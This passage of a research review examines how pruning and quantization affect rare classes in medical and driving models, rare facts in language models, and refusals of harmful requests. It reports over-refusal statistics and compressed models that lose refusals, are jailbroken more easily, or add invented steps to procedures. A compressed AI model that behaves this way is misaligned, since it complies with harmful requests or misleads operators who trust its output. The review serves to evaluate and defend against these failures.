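As pruning increased, the classifiers generally got worse at recognising rarer diseases first. For each disease, Holste and colleagues found the first sparsity at which average precision had fallen by a fifth. The rank correlation between that sparsity and the number of training images was 0.61 on the smaller collection and 0.93 on the larger one. At 95% sparsity, rarer diseases had also lost a larger share of their original precision, with a correlation of 0.75 on both collections.

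Because one X-ray can show several diseases, they redefined exemplars as the 5% of images where the pruned and unpruned networks agreed least on how to rank the possible diseases. The five rarest findings appeared 3 to 15 times more often among these exemplars than among the other images. Six radiologists reviewed 240 X-rays, half of them exemplars. They rated the exemplars as slightly harder to diagnose and slightly worse in quality, but none of the differences was statistically significant. There is therefore less reason to dismiss these images as bad data than there was for ImageNet.

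Khalid and colleagues tested whether the pattern depended on the pruning method. They trained two types of network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on the smaller X-ray collection and on a set of skin photographs with eight kinds of lesion. They compared magnitude pruning, random pruning and two methods that use gradients, SNIP and GraSP, at 20 sparsity levels with three repeats each, for a total of 960 configurations. Performance on rarer classes tended to decline earlier and further under all four methods, although some classes did not follow the trend.

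SNIP usually preserved performance best, but the comparison is not a fair test of how it chooses weights. Khalid and colleagues trained the SNIP and GraSP networks on the medical images after pruning them, whereas they applied magnitude and random pruning to fully trained networks without retraining them afterwards. SNIP's advantage may come largely from training after pruning. "Forgetting" also fits only half of the experiment, because a network pruned before it learns to read X-rays has no knowledge of rare diseases to lose and may instead fail to learn to recognise them.

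The rarest classes also have very few test images. The X-ray test set has 8,015 images labelled "No Finding" but only 55 showing a calcified aorta. If a few of those 55 move down the ranking, the class's average precision can change a lot. A class whose score varies this much is more likely to reach a 20% loss early, even if its underlying decline is no faster. Holste and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the median of 30 networks, while Khalid and colleagues had three networks.

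Another difficulty is that the same percentage fall in average precision can reflect different losses of ability on common and rare labels. A random ranking scores roughly the share of images that have the label, which is 0.38 for "No Finding" and 0.003 for a calcified aorta. Suppose the unpruned network scores 0.70 on the common label and 0.10 on the rare one. A 20% fall takes the common label's score 44% of the way to that of a random ranking, but the rare label's score only 21% of the way. If pruning moved both scores towards chance at the same rate, the rare label's score would therefore fall by 20% first. If the network lost all ability to recognise either label, the common label's score would fall by 46% and the rare one's by 97%.

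So the choice of measure probably creates part of the correlation with frequency, though it's hard to say how much. Rare diseases are also overrepresented among the X-ray exemplars, which is useful evidence of a link with rarity because it doesn't depend on average precision. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) reports a similar pattern for face photographs, where a classifier's accuracy dropped drastically on a group with 7% of the images but held steady or rose on a group with 42%.

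Average precision can also miss a kind of failure that matters in use, because it depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm goes off when a score passes a fixed threshold. If pruning lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but the alarm might not go off. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) found that pruning a collision-warning model shifted its scores before it worsened their ranking. That dataset had equal numbers of dangerous and harmless clips, so the shift was not specific to rare events.

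The rarest class is also not always the most dangerous to miss. In the skin photographs, the rarest class is dermatofibroma, a benign growth, while melanoma is one of the common classes. A developer who protected only the rarest classes would leave melanoma unprotected.

### The redundancy hypothesis

Khalid and colleagues suggest that the cause is low redundancy. A network trains on thousands of examples of a common disease, so it may develop many overlapping pathways for recognising it, but only a few for a rare disease.

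The results partly fit this idea, since rare classes also tended to suffer more under random pruning, which uses no importance scores. But random pruning severely damaged every class at low sparsity, which is where the problem with average precision is worst. The hypothesis also doesn't explain the SNIP and GraSP results as easily, because those networks learned the diseases after pruning and could have built new pathways from the remaining weights. Khalid and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and did not count pathways or measure redundancy.

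Holste and colleagues found that as sparsity increased, performance tended to deteriorate in similar ways for diseases that often occur in the same patients, so rarity may not be the only factor in what is lost. Performance on pneumomediastinum, a rare leak of air into the middle of the chest, followed performance on emphysema much more closely than the two diseases' frequencies would suggest. The network may use some of the same features for both, in which case redundant features for a more common disease could help preserve performance on a rare one. The curves may also be similar because the two diseases share test images.

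A competing explanation is that pruning harms rare classes because networks learn them badly in the first place. In the face photographs, the small group had lower accuracy than the large one before any pruning. It also had larger gradients, meaning that small changes to the weights affected its errors more. If this explanation is right, pruning would do less harm to a rare class that the network had learned well than to a common one it had learned poorly, and frequency alone would be a bad guide to which hazards need checking. Testing this would require comparing rare and common classes that start with the same accuracy and similar gradients, which none of these experiments did.

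Some uneven damage comes from avoidable mistakes in how developers prune. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer lowered accuracy by 16 points and seriously damaged performance on 17 of the types. Macro-F1, which gives each type's score equal weight, fell from 0.542 to 0.271.

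The problem was in the first layer, which had only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them, and almost half of the layer's filters lost all their inputs. When Biswas protected those 192 weights and pruned the rest as before, the drop in macro-F1 shrank from 0.271 to 0.013. The network also rescales its internal signals using averages recorded during training, and some of these were wrong after pruning. Recomputing them in the original pruned network instead, without changing any weights, reduced the drop to 0.039.

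This doesn't overturn the ImageNet results, since Hooker and colleagues pruned much larger networks gradually and, as Biswas notes, the standard implementation of their method leaves the first layer alone. It may matter more for the medical results, because ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 also rely on recorded averages. Removing most of a network's weights without retraining changes its signals, so the averages no longer match them. Recomputing the averages would take little compute and would show how much of the lost ability to recognise rare diseases is permanent.

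### What happens to heat maps

Doctors can check an image classifier's diagnosis with a heat map, which marks the parts of the image that contributed most to it. If pruning affected these maps in the same way as the diagnoses, a doctor might be able to tell from a strange map that the network no longer recognised a rare disease. Khalid and colleagues tested maps produced by Grad-CAM, a common method that weights a network's internal features by their gradients.

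*Stability* measured how much the most important 20% of pixels before pruning overlapped with the most important 20% after. *Faithfulness* measured how much the network's confidence fell as the important areas were covered step by step. A large fall means the network was using those areas.

Both measures depended mainly on the pruning method, and neither varied consistently with class frequency. Magnitude pruning left the maps almost unchanged at low sparsity but ruined them at high sparsity. Random pruning ruined them almost immediately. With SNIP and GraSP, the maps remained faithful even at high sparsity, when the diagnoses were getting worse. The extra training may again have caused some of this difference.

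Magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity left 99–100% of the gradients used to make the Grad-CAM maps near zero, though many features were still active. Grad-CAM needs both gradients and active features, so the loss of gradients probably explains why the maps went blank. A blank map may therefore reflect the limits of Grad-CAM as much as a change in which parts of the image the network uses.

A sensible heat map is therefore poor evidence that a pruned network still recognises rare diseases. But the finding that frequency made no difference is less secure than the effect of the pruning method. Khalid and colleagues calculated both measures on 500 test images per dataset, chosen to preserve the original class frequencies. Such a sample should contain about one X-ray with a calcified aorta and eight photographs of dermatofibroma. The faithfulness test also left out cases where the network gave the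 correct disease a probability below 1%, which are the cases where it had most clearly missed the disease.

### Rare situations on the road

In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to everyday hazards. They pruned Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a driving model that takes in camera images, writes a short account of the situation and plans a path. They used several methods to remove 24% of its parameters and did not retrain it. For each video clip, they measured the average distance between the human driver's path over the next 6.4 seconds and the closest of six paths from the model.

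Two of the methods, Týr-the-Pruner and Kim and colleagues' MoOP, tied on ordinary clips. Týr-the-Pruner searches for the best amount to remove from each layer. MoOP keeps any part that matters for either the written account or the path.

| Model | Error on 500 ordinary clips | Error on 1,271 long-tail clips | Simulated driving score | Questions about driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.842 m | 0.928 m | 0.750 | 73.2% |
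| Týr-the-Pruner | 0.950 m | 1.178 m | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| MoOP | 0.950 m | 1.038 m | 0.828 | 68.8% |

Týr-the-Pruner and MoOP each added 0.108 metres of error on ordinary clips. On unusual clips, Týr-the-Pruner added 0.250 metres and MoOP added 0.110. A developer who tested only ordinary clips would have missed this difference. MoOP's result also shows that pruning doesn't have to add much more error on unusual clips than on ordinary ones, even though Kim and colleagues had deliberately kept clips listed as unusual out of its calibration data.

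The unpruned model may have seen the 1,271 long-tail clips during training. On a separate set of 262 unusual clips, MoOP's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. Distance from a human driver's path is also an indirect measure of hazard recognition, because a model can miss a cyclist and still plan roughly the right path if the cyclist stays out of the way.

The questions about driving scenes test recognition more directly. The model pruned with Týr-the-Pruner scored no better than the 37.6% it would have got by always answering "yes", although it drove at least as well as the unpruned model in simulation. In one scene with a green traffic light, it answered that there were no traffic lights. Some of its other answers were meaningless fragments, such as "4", so pruning may have damaged its ability to answer questions more than its visual recognition. In any case, traffic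 lights are common, and an ordinary test of 500 questions was enough to expose the failure.

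## Do compressed language models forget rare facts first?

Pruned image classifiers tended to lose rare classes before common ones. Researchers can test language models in a similar way by estimating how well known each fact is and then checking which answers disappear after compression. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 11 quantization and pruning methods in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, and their main result goes against the worry that compressed models forget rare facts first.

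They compressed three models with eight to nine billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it. Most of their results come from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions built from a public database of facts. They ranked the questions by how many people view each subject's Wikipedia page, then split them into equal thirds called head, middle and tail. The models answered from memory, and a reply counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

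Before compression, Llama answered 26.0% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy was about 30 points higher on the head than on the middle or tail. A loss of five points would therefore be much more serious for the tail than for the head. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues divide each group's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before:

r_g = accuracy of the compressed model on group g / accuracy of the original on group g.

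This is the *retention rate*. The *relative retention shift* compares it with r, the same ratio for all the questions together:

RS_g = 100 × (r_g − r).

If a compressed model keeps 80% of its accuracy overall and 90% on the tail, the tail's shift is +10 points.

Well-known facts stayed the most accurate group unless compression had ruined the model altogether. But rare facts kept a larger proportion of their original accuracy than well-known facts did in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting.

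| Compression | Tail shift (points) | Head shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant | within 5.3 of zero | within 5.3 of zero |
| 50% of weights pruned | +16.5 to +28.4 | −13.8 to −1.3 |
| N:M pruning | +22.7 to +39.5 | −14.4 to −3.6 |

*N:M pruning* keeps a fixed number of weights in every small block, such as two out of every four, because some chips can run that pattern faster.

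Taken at face value, these results contradict the simple claim that compression erases rare facts first. With the common four-bit methods, popularity made little difference. The pattern was also weaker on Head-to-Tail, a second set of 18,171 questions, where rare facts had the higher retention rate in 82 of 105 combinations.

### Lucky answers can flatter the tail

A model with no information about an obscure person might still guess correctly that the person was a "politician", and its compressed version might make the same guess. Lucky guesses like this would make rare knowledge seem to survive compression better than it does.

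Suppose the original model gets 10% of tail questions and 40% of head questions right, and that four percentage points of each score come from lucky guesses. It then knows the answers to 6% of the tail questions and 36% of the head questions. If compression destroys half of that knowledge in each group but the model still gains four points from guessing, it scores 3 + 4 = 7% on the tail and 18 + 4 = 22% on the head. The retention rates are 70% for the tail and 55% for the head, although the model has forgotten the same share of both.

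This is a possible explanation of the PopQA pattern, not a finding. Luck would have to be very common to explain all of it. If compression keeps a share k of real knowledge in every group, and luck makes up a share λ_g of a group's original right answers and λ of all right answers, then

RS_g = 100 × (1 − k) × (λ_g − λ).

Even if k were zero, a shift of +39.5 points would require at least 39.5% of the right answers on the tail to come from luck.

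Another way to check for luck is to count only the answers that compression turned from right to wrong. Wu and colleagues call the share of such answers the knowledge-loss rate. Their printed formula divides by all the questions in a group, but their results make sense only if they divided by the number that the original model got right. For example, one mild setting has a loss rate of 35%, but Llama answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly before compression, so it could not have gone from right to wrong on 35% of all the questions.

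On PopQA, the head had the higher loss rate in 93 of 105 combinations, so the tail's advantage there doesn't depend on the compressed model getting new questions right. On Head-to-Tail, the head had the higher loss rate in only 48, so in about a third of the combinations the tail kept more of its accuracy only because the compressed model correctly answered some questions that the original had got wrong. Compression adds no knowledge, so many of those new correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

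The size of this distortion is easier to estimate on multiple-choice tests, because we know how often a blind guess succeeds. Von Rad and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a four-option exam in ten high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and five low-resource languages, which have less. They found no consistent extra loss in the low-resource languages, although after half the weights were pruned with Wanda, the model kept 75% of its score in the high-resource languages and 67% in the low-resource ones.

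But blind guessing scores 25% on such an exam. If we subtract 25 points from every score before dividing, the pruned model kept 57% of its ability in the high-resource languages and only 30% in the low-resource ones. The same correction gives 71% and 55% for SparseGPT, and 62% and 46% for a distilled model. For the four-bit method AWQ the gap disappears (93% and 98%), and for Wanda on Qwen-2.5-7B it is smaller (86% and 78%). So pruning and distillation probably hurt the less common languages more, and guessing hid much of the difference. A similar correction might shrink or reverse the PopQA result, but nobody knows how often the models guessed right on that test.

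### Facts that few models know

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring rarity differently. They tested four models of about two to four billion weights on 2,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions. For each question a model got right, they counted how many of the other three uncompressed models also got it right. Then they quantized the model's *activations*, the signals that pass through the network, to four bits.

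At the best setting for each model, quantization lost 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model gave. It lost only 6–9% of the correct answers that all three other models gave, except in the smallest model, which lost 19%. The odds of losing an answer roughly halved with each additional model that gave it. This agrees with Wang and Bagci's finding that compression removes rare short answers first.

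Among right answers to which the original model had assigned similar probabilities, those that no other model gave were still lost far more often, so the model's own uncertainty does not fully explain the effect. This is some evidence against thin margins as the cause, although an answer's probability is not the same as its margin over the runner-up. Random noise also removed mainly the answers that few models gave, so the pattern can arise without an error that targets those answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, Gaussian noise with the same power as the quantization error removed more than twice as many right answers as quantization did, although perplexity was almost the same.

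Some facts may have less support inside a network. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and Pythia models relied on about 15–20 extra highly influential neurons to predict rarer tokens. Compression might easily break a fact that depends on so few neurons, but Liu did not compress the models.

Lucky guesses could exaggerate the loss of rare knowledge in this experiment. If one model guesses correctly where three others fail, its answer looks like rare knowledge, and a small disturbance that changes the guess looks like forgetting. At its best setting, each model lost 139–164 correct answers and gained 44–58 new ones. If random changes produce gains and losses equally often, they account for roughly a third of the losses, and perhaps more among the rarest answers.

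The two experiments may disagree mainly because page views measure the popularity of a question's subject rather than how well known the fact itself is. A question about a film star's mother belongs to the head even if the training data hardly mention her. The original Llama also got only about one in six tail facts right. These are an unusual selection, and may be facts that it had learned particularly well or that were easy to guess.

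### Reasoning suffers more than recall

Von Rad and colleagues also compared different abilities. They divided each compressed model's score by the original's, then averaged the results within each ability. These are the percentages that versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept:

| Compression | Knowledge | Languages and social bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
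| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| Distillation, half the layers | 92.3 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

Factual recall held up best in most cases, while multi-step reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following got worse. The instruction-following figures are rough because they come from a single test of 300 prompts.

Guessing inflates the knowledge scores too, since those tests are all multiple choice. Once we subtract 25 points for chance, the Wanda-pruned model kept about 43% of its MMLU score. It kept 25% of its score on each of two maths tests that aren't multiple choice. The model still lost more on maths than on MMLU, but the gap is much smaller than it appears in the table. The correction makes almost no difference for the distilled model, whose MMLU score barely fell.

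Compression makes models worse at multi-step problems partly because errors accumulate. If accuracy on each step drops from 99% to 97%, accuracy on a one-step question falls by two points, while accuracy on a ten-step problem falls from about 90% to 74%. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) supports this account. Among the maths problems that models failed only after quantization, a larger share of the errors involved choosing a method or carrying it out.

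The choice of calibration data also affects how much reasoning ability a pruned model keeps. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama with SparseGPT, it scored 55.0% on school arithmetic if they calibrated on reasoning problems, compared with 36.9% if they used web text. Its MMLU score was also higher. So part of the apparent fragility of reasoning came from calibrating on unsuitable text, as we would expect if pruning harms reasoning partly because it is rare in the calibration data. Quantized models did not consistently benefit from the change.

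Knowledge and reasoning scores did little to predict safety. Across 17 compressed models, the rank correlation between overall performance and a combined safety score was −0.04. With so few models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction, but this result gives developers no reason to treat a good benchmark score as evidence that compression preserved a model's refusals.

### Confident errors and hidden changes in bias

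Losing a rare fact would do less harm if the compressed model gave its wrong answer with low confidence. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to each token of its answer, then adjusted it to match how often such answers were right. After four-bit GPTQ, Llama's median confidence in newly wrong answers was 0.50 on the tail and 0.60 on the head. Because confidence was matched to accuracy, and even the original model was right only 26.0% of the time, these values are about twice the confidence of a typical answer. A system that flagged only low-confidence replies would have missed many of these errors.

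Some confident errors are normal, because about half of all answers with an adjusted confidence of 0.5 should be wrong. Confidence was higher on head facts in only 55 of the 105 combinations on PopQA.

Average scores can also hide changes in social bias. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations in stereotypical ways. After OmniQuant reduced Llama to three bits, Llama's bias toward the stereotypical answer rose by about six points for male pronouns and fell by about four for female ones, leaving the overall change close to zero.

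Among many occupations and settings, the largest change was for the word "secretary". After SparseGPT removed two of every four weights, the score for female secretaries fell by 53.1 points, from 71.9% to 18.8%, while the overall stereotype score fell by 2.2 points. Chance probably exaggerates the 53.1-point drop, since it is the largest of many results, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −77.7 to −14.1. The same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 7.1 to 43.4, which would have given a developer plenty of warning. The smaller changes at three bits are more relevant to models that someone might release.

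In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) measured bias in three models at five levels of precision. They gave the models 12,148 questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown". A question might mention an older and a younger person, then ask which of them is bad with computers. They asked each question five times and selected those on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer. The table shows the share of these on which the quantized model chose it at least once.

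| Bits per weight | Questions with new stereotyped answers | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1–0.9% | −0.2% to +0.1% |
| 6 | 0.3–1.3% | +0.4% to +1.5% |
| 4 | 2.2–5.6% | +2.8% to +10.5% |
| 3 | 6.0–21.1% | +10.2% to +83.3% |

Some stereotyped answers would have appeared if Rath and Maliakkal had run the original models again. But the 8-bit models are almost identical to the originals, so their low rates suggest that this noise is small. The changes at four bits are probably real, and a developer who accepted a 3% rise in perplexity could have missed them.

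In Rath and Maliakkal's averages, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points, and answers choosing the person who did *not* fit the stereotype rose by 6.6. This nearly even split suggests that, on average, the models mostly got worse at withholding judgement and guessed in both directions. Rath and Maliakkal conclude more specifically that the models fell back on stereotypes from their early training. Guessing doesn't explain every case, because Mistral-7B chose the stereotype more than a third of the time at 3 bits, more than random choice would produce.

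The original model may have been uncertain about many of the affected answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also links changes in bias to such uncertainty. It treats its rates of change on some datasets as upper limits, because only 40–55% of the changes its automatic judge flagged there were genuine.

### Rarity, difficulty or kind of task?

Popularity is a poor guide to which facts a compressed model will lose. Wu and colleagues found that compressed models kept a larger share of their accuracy on unpopular facts than on popular ones, but lucky guesses and the choice of questions could explain some or all of that difference. The number of other models that know a fact predicts its loss much better, at least under activation quantization, where the answers known to the fewest models disappeared about six times as often as the most widely known ones.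 This number reflects difficulty as well as rarity, since a fact may be hard to learn even if it appears often.

The kind of task matters most when comparing abilities. Models kept single-step recall better than long calculations, even though school arithmetic is a common subject. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with broad knowledge surviving better than long-tail and context-dependent abilities. But nobody has yet compared the effects of rarity, difficulty and kind of task on the same facts. An equal-margin comparison of rare and common facts could help separate these effects if it tested each fact both directly and as part of a longer problem.

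To give the bromide warning, a model has to know that bromide is poisonous and mention it when the user has asked only about replacing salt. A compressed model might correctly say that sodium bromide is toxic when asked directly but leave the warning out of its advice on replacing salt, and a test of factual recall would not catch that failure.

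## Do refusals survive pruning and quantization?

Developers train refusals with many examples, so we might expect refusals to survive compression better than obscure facts do. Lightly quantized models mostly keep refusing harmful requests, and some refuse more often than the original. But a few lose over half their refusals while their other answers still score well, so a developer could easily release one by mistake.

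### Good quality scores with fewer refusals

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six open models with about one to seven billion weights each. Most use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, with between eight and about two bits per weight. Another 11 use the four-bit methods AWQ or GPTQ.

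Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with a reference answer's. The safety test had 468 prompts covering refusals, truthfulness and bias, and another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the replies. A compressed model counted as a *hidden danger* if its quality fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Nine models qualified, and one more missed only because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

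| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
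| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models. In 22 GGUF models with four to eight bits per weight, the refusal rate, as scored by the judge, never changed by more than 2.7 points, although Kadadekar rejected one of the four-bit models after further safety checks. AWQ and GPTQ also store about four bits per weight, so the number of bits can't be the whole explanation.

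Changes in quality did not predict even whether safety would rise or fall. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

The largest losses are probably real, but the smaller ones are less certain. Every loss in the table is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests that each refusal rate comes from about 220 prompts. A 12.3-point loss would then be 27 refusals, more than chance would usually produce. But the audit counts refusals in two ways, by matching stock phrases and by using the judge's labels, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one Mistral-7B model. By the judge's count, no three-bit model changed by more than 8.2 points, so the three-bit Llama model in the table would not have met the ten-point rule. Very large changes do appear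 in the judge's count, up to 56.8 points with AWQ and 51.4 with GPTQ. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category, but no human checked the labels.

The quality scores may also be unreliable. Quantization is unlikely to have made a one-billion-weight model 8 points better, so the gain in BERTScore may reflect a change in the length or style of its answers. A harder test, such as arithmetic, might have exposed the damage. The AWQ and GPTQ models also ran in different software from the GGUF models. If that software formatted prompts differently, part of the gap between them would come from the formatting rather than from quantization.

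The losses also seem to depend on model size. With AWQ and GPTQ, they were above 60 points in the one-billion-weight Llama, just over 20 in the three-billion-weight one, and 12 to 16 in Mistral-7B. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found that the same two methods changed the share of safe replies to harmful English requests by less than five points in three models of seven to eight billion weights. Kadadekar tested only single messages in English and no models above the seven-billion class, so the audit is weak evidence about the largest models or long conversations.

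Models that lost refusals also worded their remaining ones differently, with more varied openings and longer text, which may help developers identify these models. Kadadekar combined four such signs into an index that flagged all ten models in the table and cleared 23 of the other 35. The index was tuned on these same models, so it may work less well on others. The change in wording could also mean that some of the losses are not real, because a phrase matcher misses refusals that use phrases not on its list.

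### Why some compressed models refuse more

*Compressed but Compromised?*, a NeurIPS workshop paper from 2025, found that removing 10–30% of the weights, or quantizing them to as few as four bits, instead made models more resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. Heavier compression made them more vulnerable. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) tested models after light Wanda pruning, using 225 malicious tasks in ten adversarial wordings, and reported a similar benefit in LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna but little change in Mistral.

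These results and Kadadekar's can both be right, partly because gains and losses cancel out in a refusal rate, as they do in average accuracy. If compression turns six refusals into harmful answers and ten harmful answers into refusals, the model looks safer, but one of the six lost refusals could involve an unusual hazard.

A compressed model might also refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and a jailbreak test would record this as better resistance. Models that refuse more harmless requests aren't always safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% and complied with 0.3%. These results compare different models, so compression could still make a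 single model refuse more of both kinds of request. Checking for this requires testing the same compressed model on harmless requests as well.

A damaged model can also look safe because it cannot give a useful harmful answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* counts genuine refusals separately from incoherent replies. Light Wanda pruning made the tested model less safe. At 50% sparsity, the model complied less often, but only because many more of its replies were incoherent. With four-bit quantization, 33.9% of replies were genuine refusals and 1.9% were incoherent.

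The same thing may have happened in von Rad and colleagues' comparison. Their safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal, each measured relative to the original model, which scores 100.

| Compression | Safety score, Llama-3.1-8B | Safety score, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 100.7 | 76.7 |
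| Wanda, two of every four weights | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 99.1 | 92.3 |

Removing two of every four weights damaged Qwen's reasoning far more than removing 50% of its weights without that constraint, yet the more damaged versions scored higher on safety. This may be because they were worse at following instructions, including harmful ones. The table also shows that the effect of pruning varied by model. Pruning to 50% left Llama's score intact but lowered Qwen's by more than 20 points. GPTQ lowered both models' scores.

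As compression increases, safety can degrade gradually or suddenly, depending on the model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantized the key-value cache, a model's working record of the text so far, instead of the model's weights. One safety measure for Gemma-2 went from 0.8% to 91.8% when precision changed by one bit, while other models got worse gradually. The paper attributes the sudden change to narrow refusal margins. If many refusals have similar, narrow margins, a slightly larger disturbance can flip most of them at once, and tests at the previous level of precision would give little warning.

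In an experiment described in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Razan and Shivam compared real four-bit quantization errors with random noise. The refusals that broke were the weakest in the original model. But random noise predicted fewer flips than quantization caused, so quantization error probably affects refusals in a way that noise of the same size does not.

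The pruning method may explain why even light compression sometimes does serious harm. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning severely weakened refusals at only 10–20% sparsity, within the range where Wanda pruning had seemed to help. It suggests that the weights responsible for safe behaviour tend to be small, so magnitude pruning removes them early. Wanda keeps a small weight if its input is strong enough. However, the Wanda and magnitude experiments used different models, and the loss from magnitude pruning varied between models.

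*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by applying one method to nine mixture-of-experts models and checking each prompt before and after. The method runs only about two-thirds of the usual experts for each token, which makes a model faster without shrinking its file. The prompts were 472 harmful requests, presented both plainly and with wording that discouraged refusal.

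With that wording, the share of requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmfully rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Two other models became significantly less safe, by 9.5 and 6.6 points, while accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by less than two points in all three. Two models became safer. Rerunning the unmodified models never changed the overall share by more than 2.75 points, so the larger shifts aren't noise. Human reviewers found a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with the automatic judge's 18.4, which suggests that the judge overestimated it somewhat.

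Nearly all of the increase came from the start of the exchange. When the researchers ran every expert for the prompt and the first token of the reply, at most 0.9 points of it remained. A reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so a small disturbance to the opening can change the rest of the reply.

### Extra steps in harmless tasks

A compressed model can also be dangerous when it answers a request it should answer. Kennedy and Kennedy used no harmful requests, but their compressed Mistral-7B added steps to written procedures. The right response was to list the procedure exactly, so a refusal test could not have found the fault.

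Each procedure has ten ordered steps and an eleventh that depends on a condition, such as whether a system is in maintenance mode. Each compressed version of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was compared with the original 144 times, using 24 procedures, two versions of each question and three random seeds. The main comparison for Qwen3-8B used only 12 procedures. A step counts as invented if it appears elsewhere in the collection but doesn't belong to the right procedure. Each prompt also contained a second procedure, and steps copied from it count as invented. The errors may therefore be more often mix-ups between two procedures than fabrications, though the difference matters little to an operator who follows the list.

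The compressed models passed a 513-question version of MMLU and a check that compares their internal signals with the original's on random inputs. One compressed Qwen3-8B preserved the original's output better than a comparison model did on one test, but it listed 0.64 more wrong steps per query than the original. Another Qwen3-8B build listed 0.21 more wrong steps per query. Kennedy and Kennedy count this second build as passing the perplexity check, but its perplexity was 17% above the original's, which exceeds their stated limit of 15%. Mistral-7B is therefore the only clear case of a model that passed the perplexity check and then failed.

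Kennedy and Kennedy think that the structure of the compression error matters more than its size. Low-rank truncation discards whole patterns from a table of weights, so its errors have a pattern too, while pruning errors are more scattered. They measure two properties of the error:

coherent fraction = squared error in its eight strongest patterns / total squared error

error rate = total squared error / total squared size of the original weights

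They flag a model if its coherent fraction is above 0.007 and its error rate is above 0.01. This rule needs no test prompts, and it correctly classified all six compressed versions of Mistral and Llama they tried. But they chose the thresholds using those six, and the coherent fractions of the pruned models (0.0054 and 0.0060) were close to those of the truncated ones (0.0079 to 0.0090). Quantization with a large enough error also added about 0.1 wrong steps per query, so truncation isn't the only method that can cause the fault.

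### Can developers protect or restore refusals?

One approach is to find the parts of a model that support refusals and leave them uncompressed. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) applies this to dynamic pruning, which decides which parts of a model to skip while it is running. The researchers first recorded the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. When the activity on a new prompt is more like that recorded on harmful prompts, their method keeps the channels that were most active on those prompts. Otherwise it prunes as usual.

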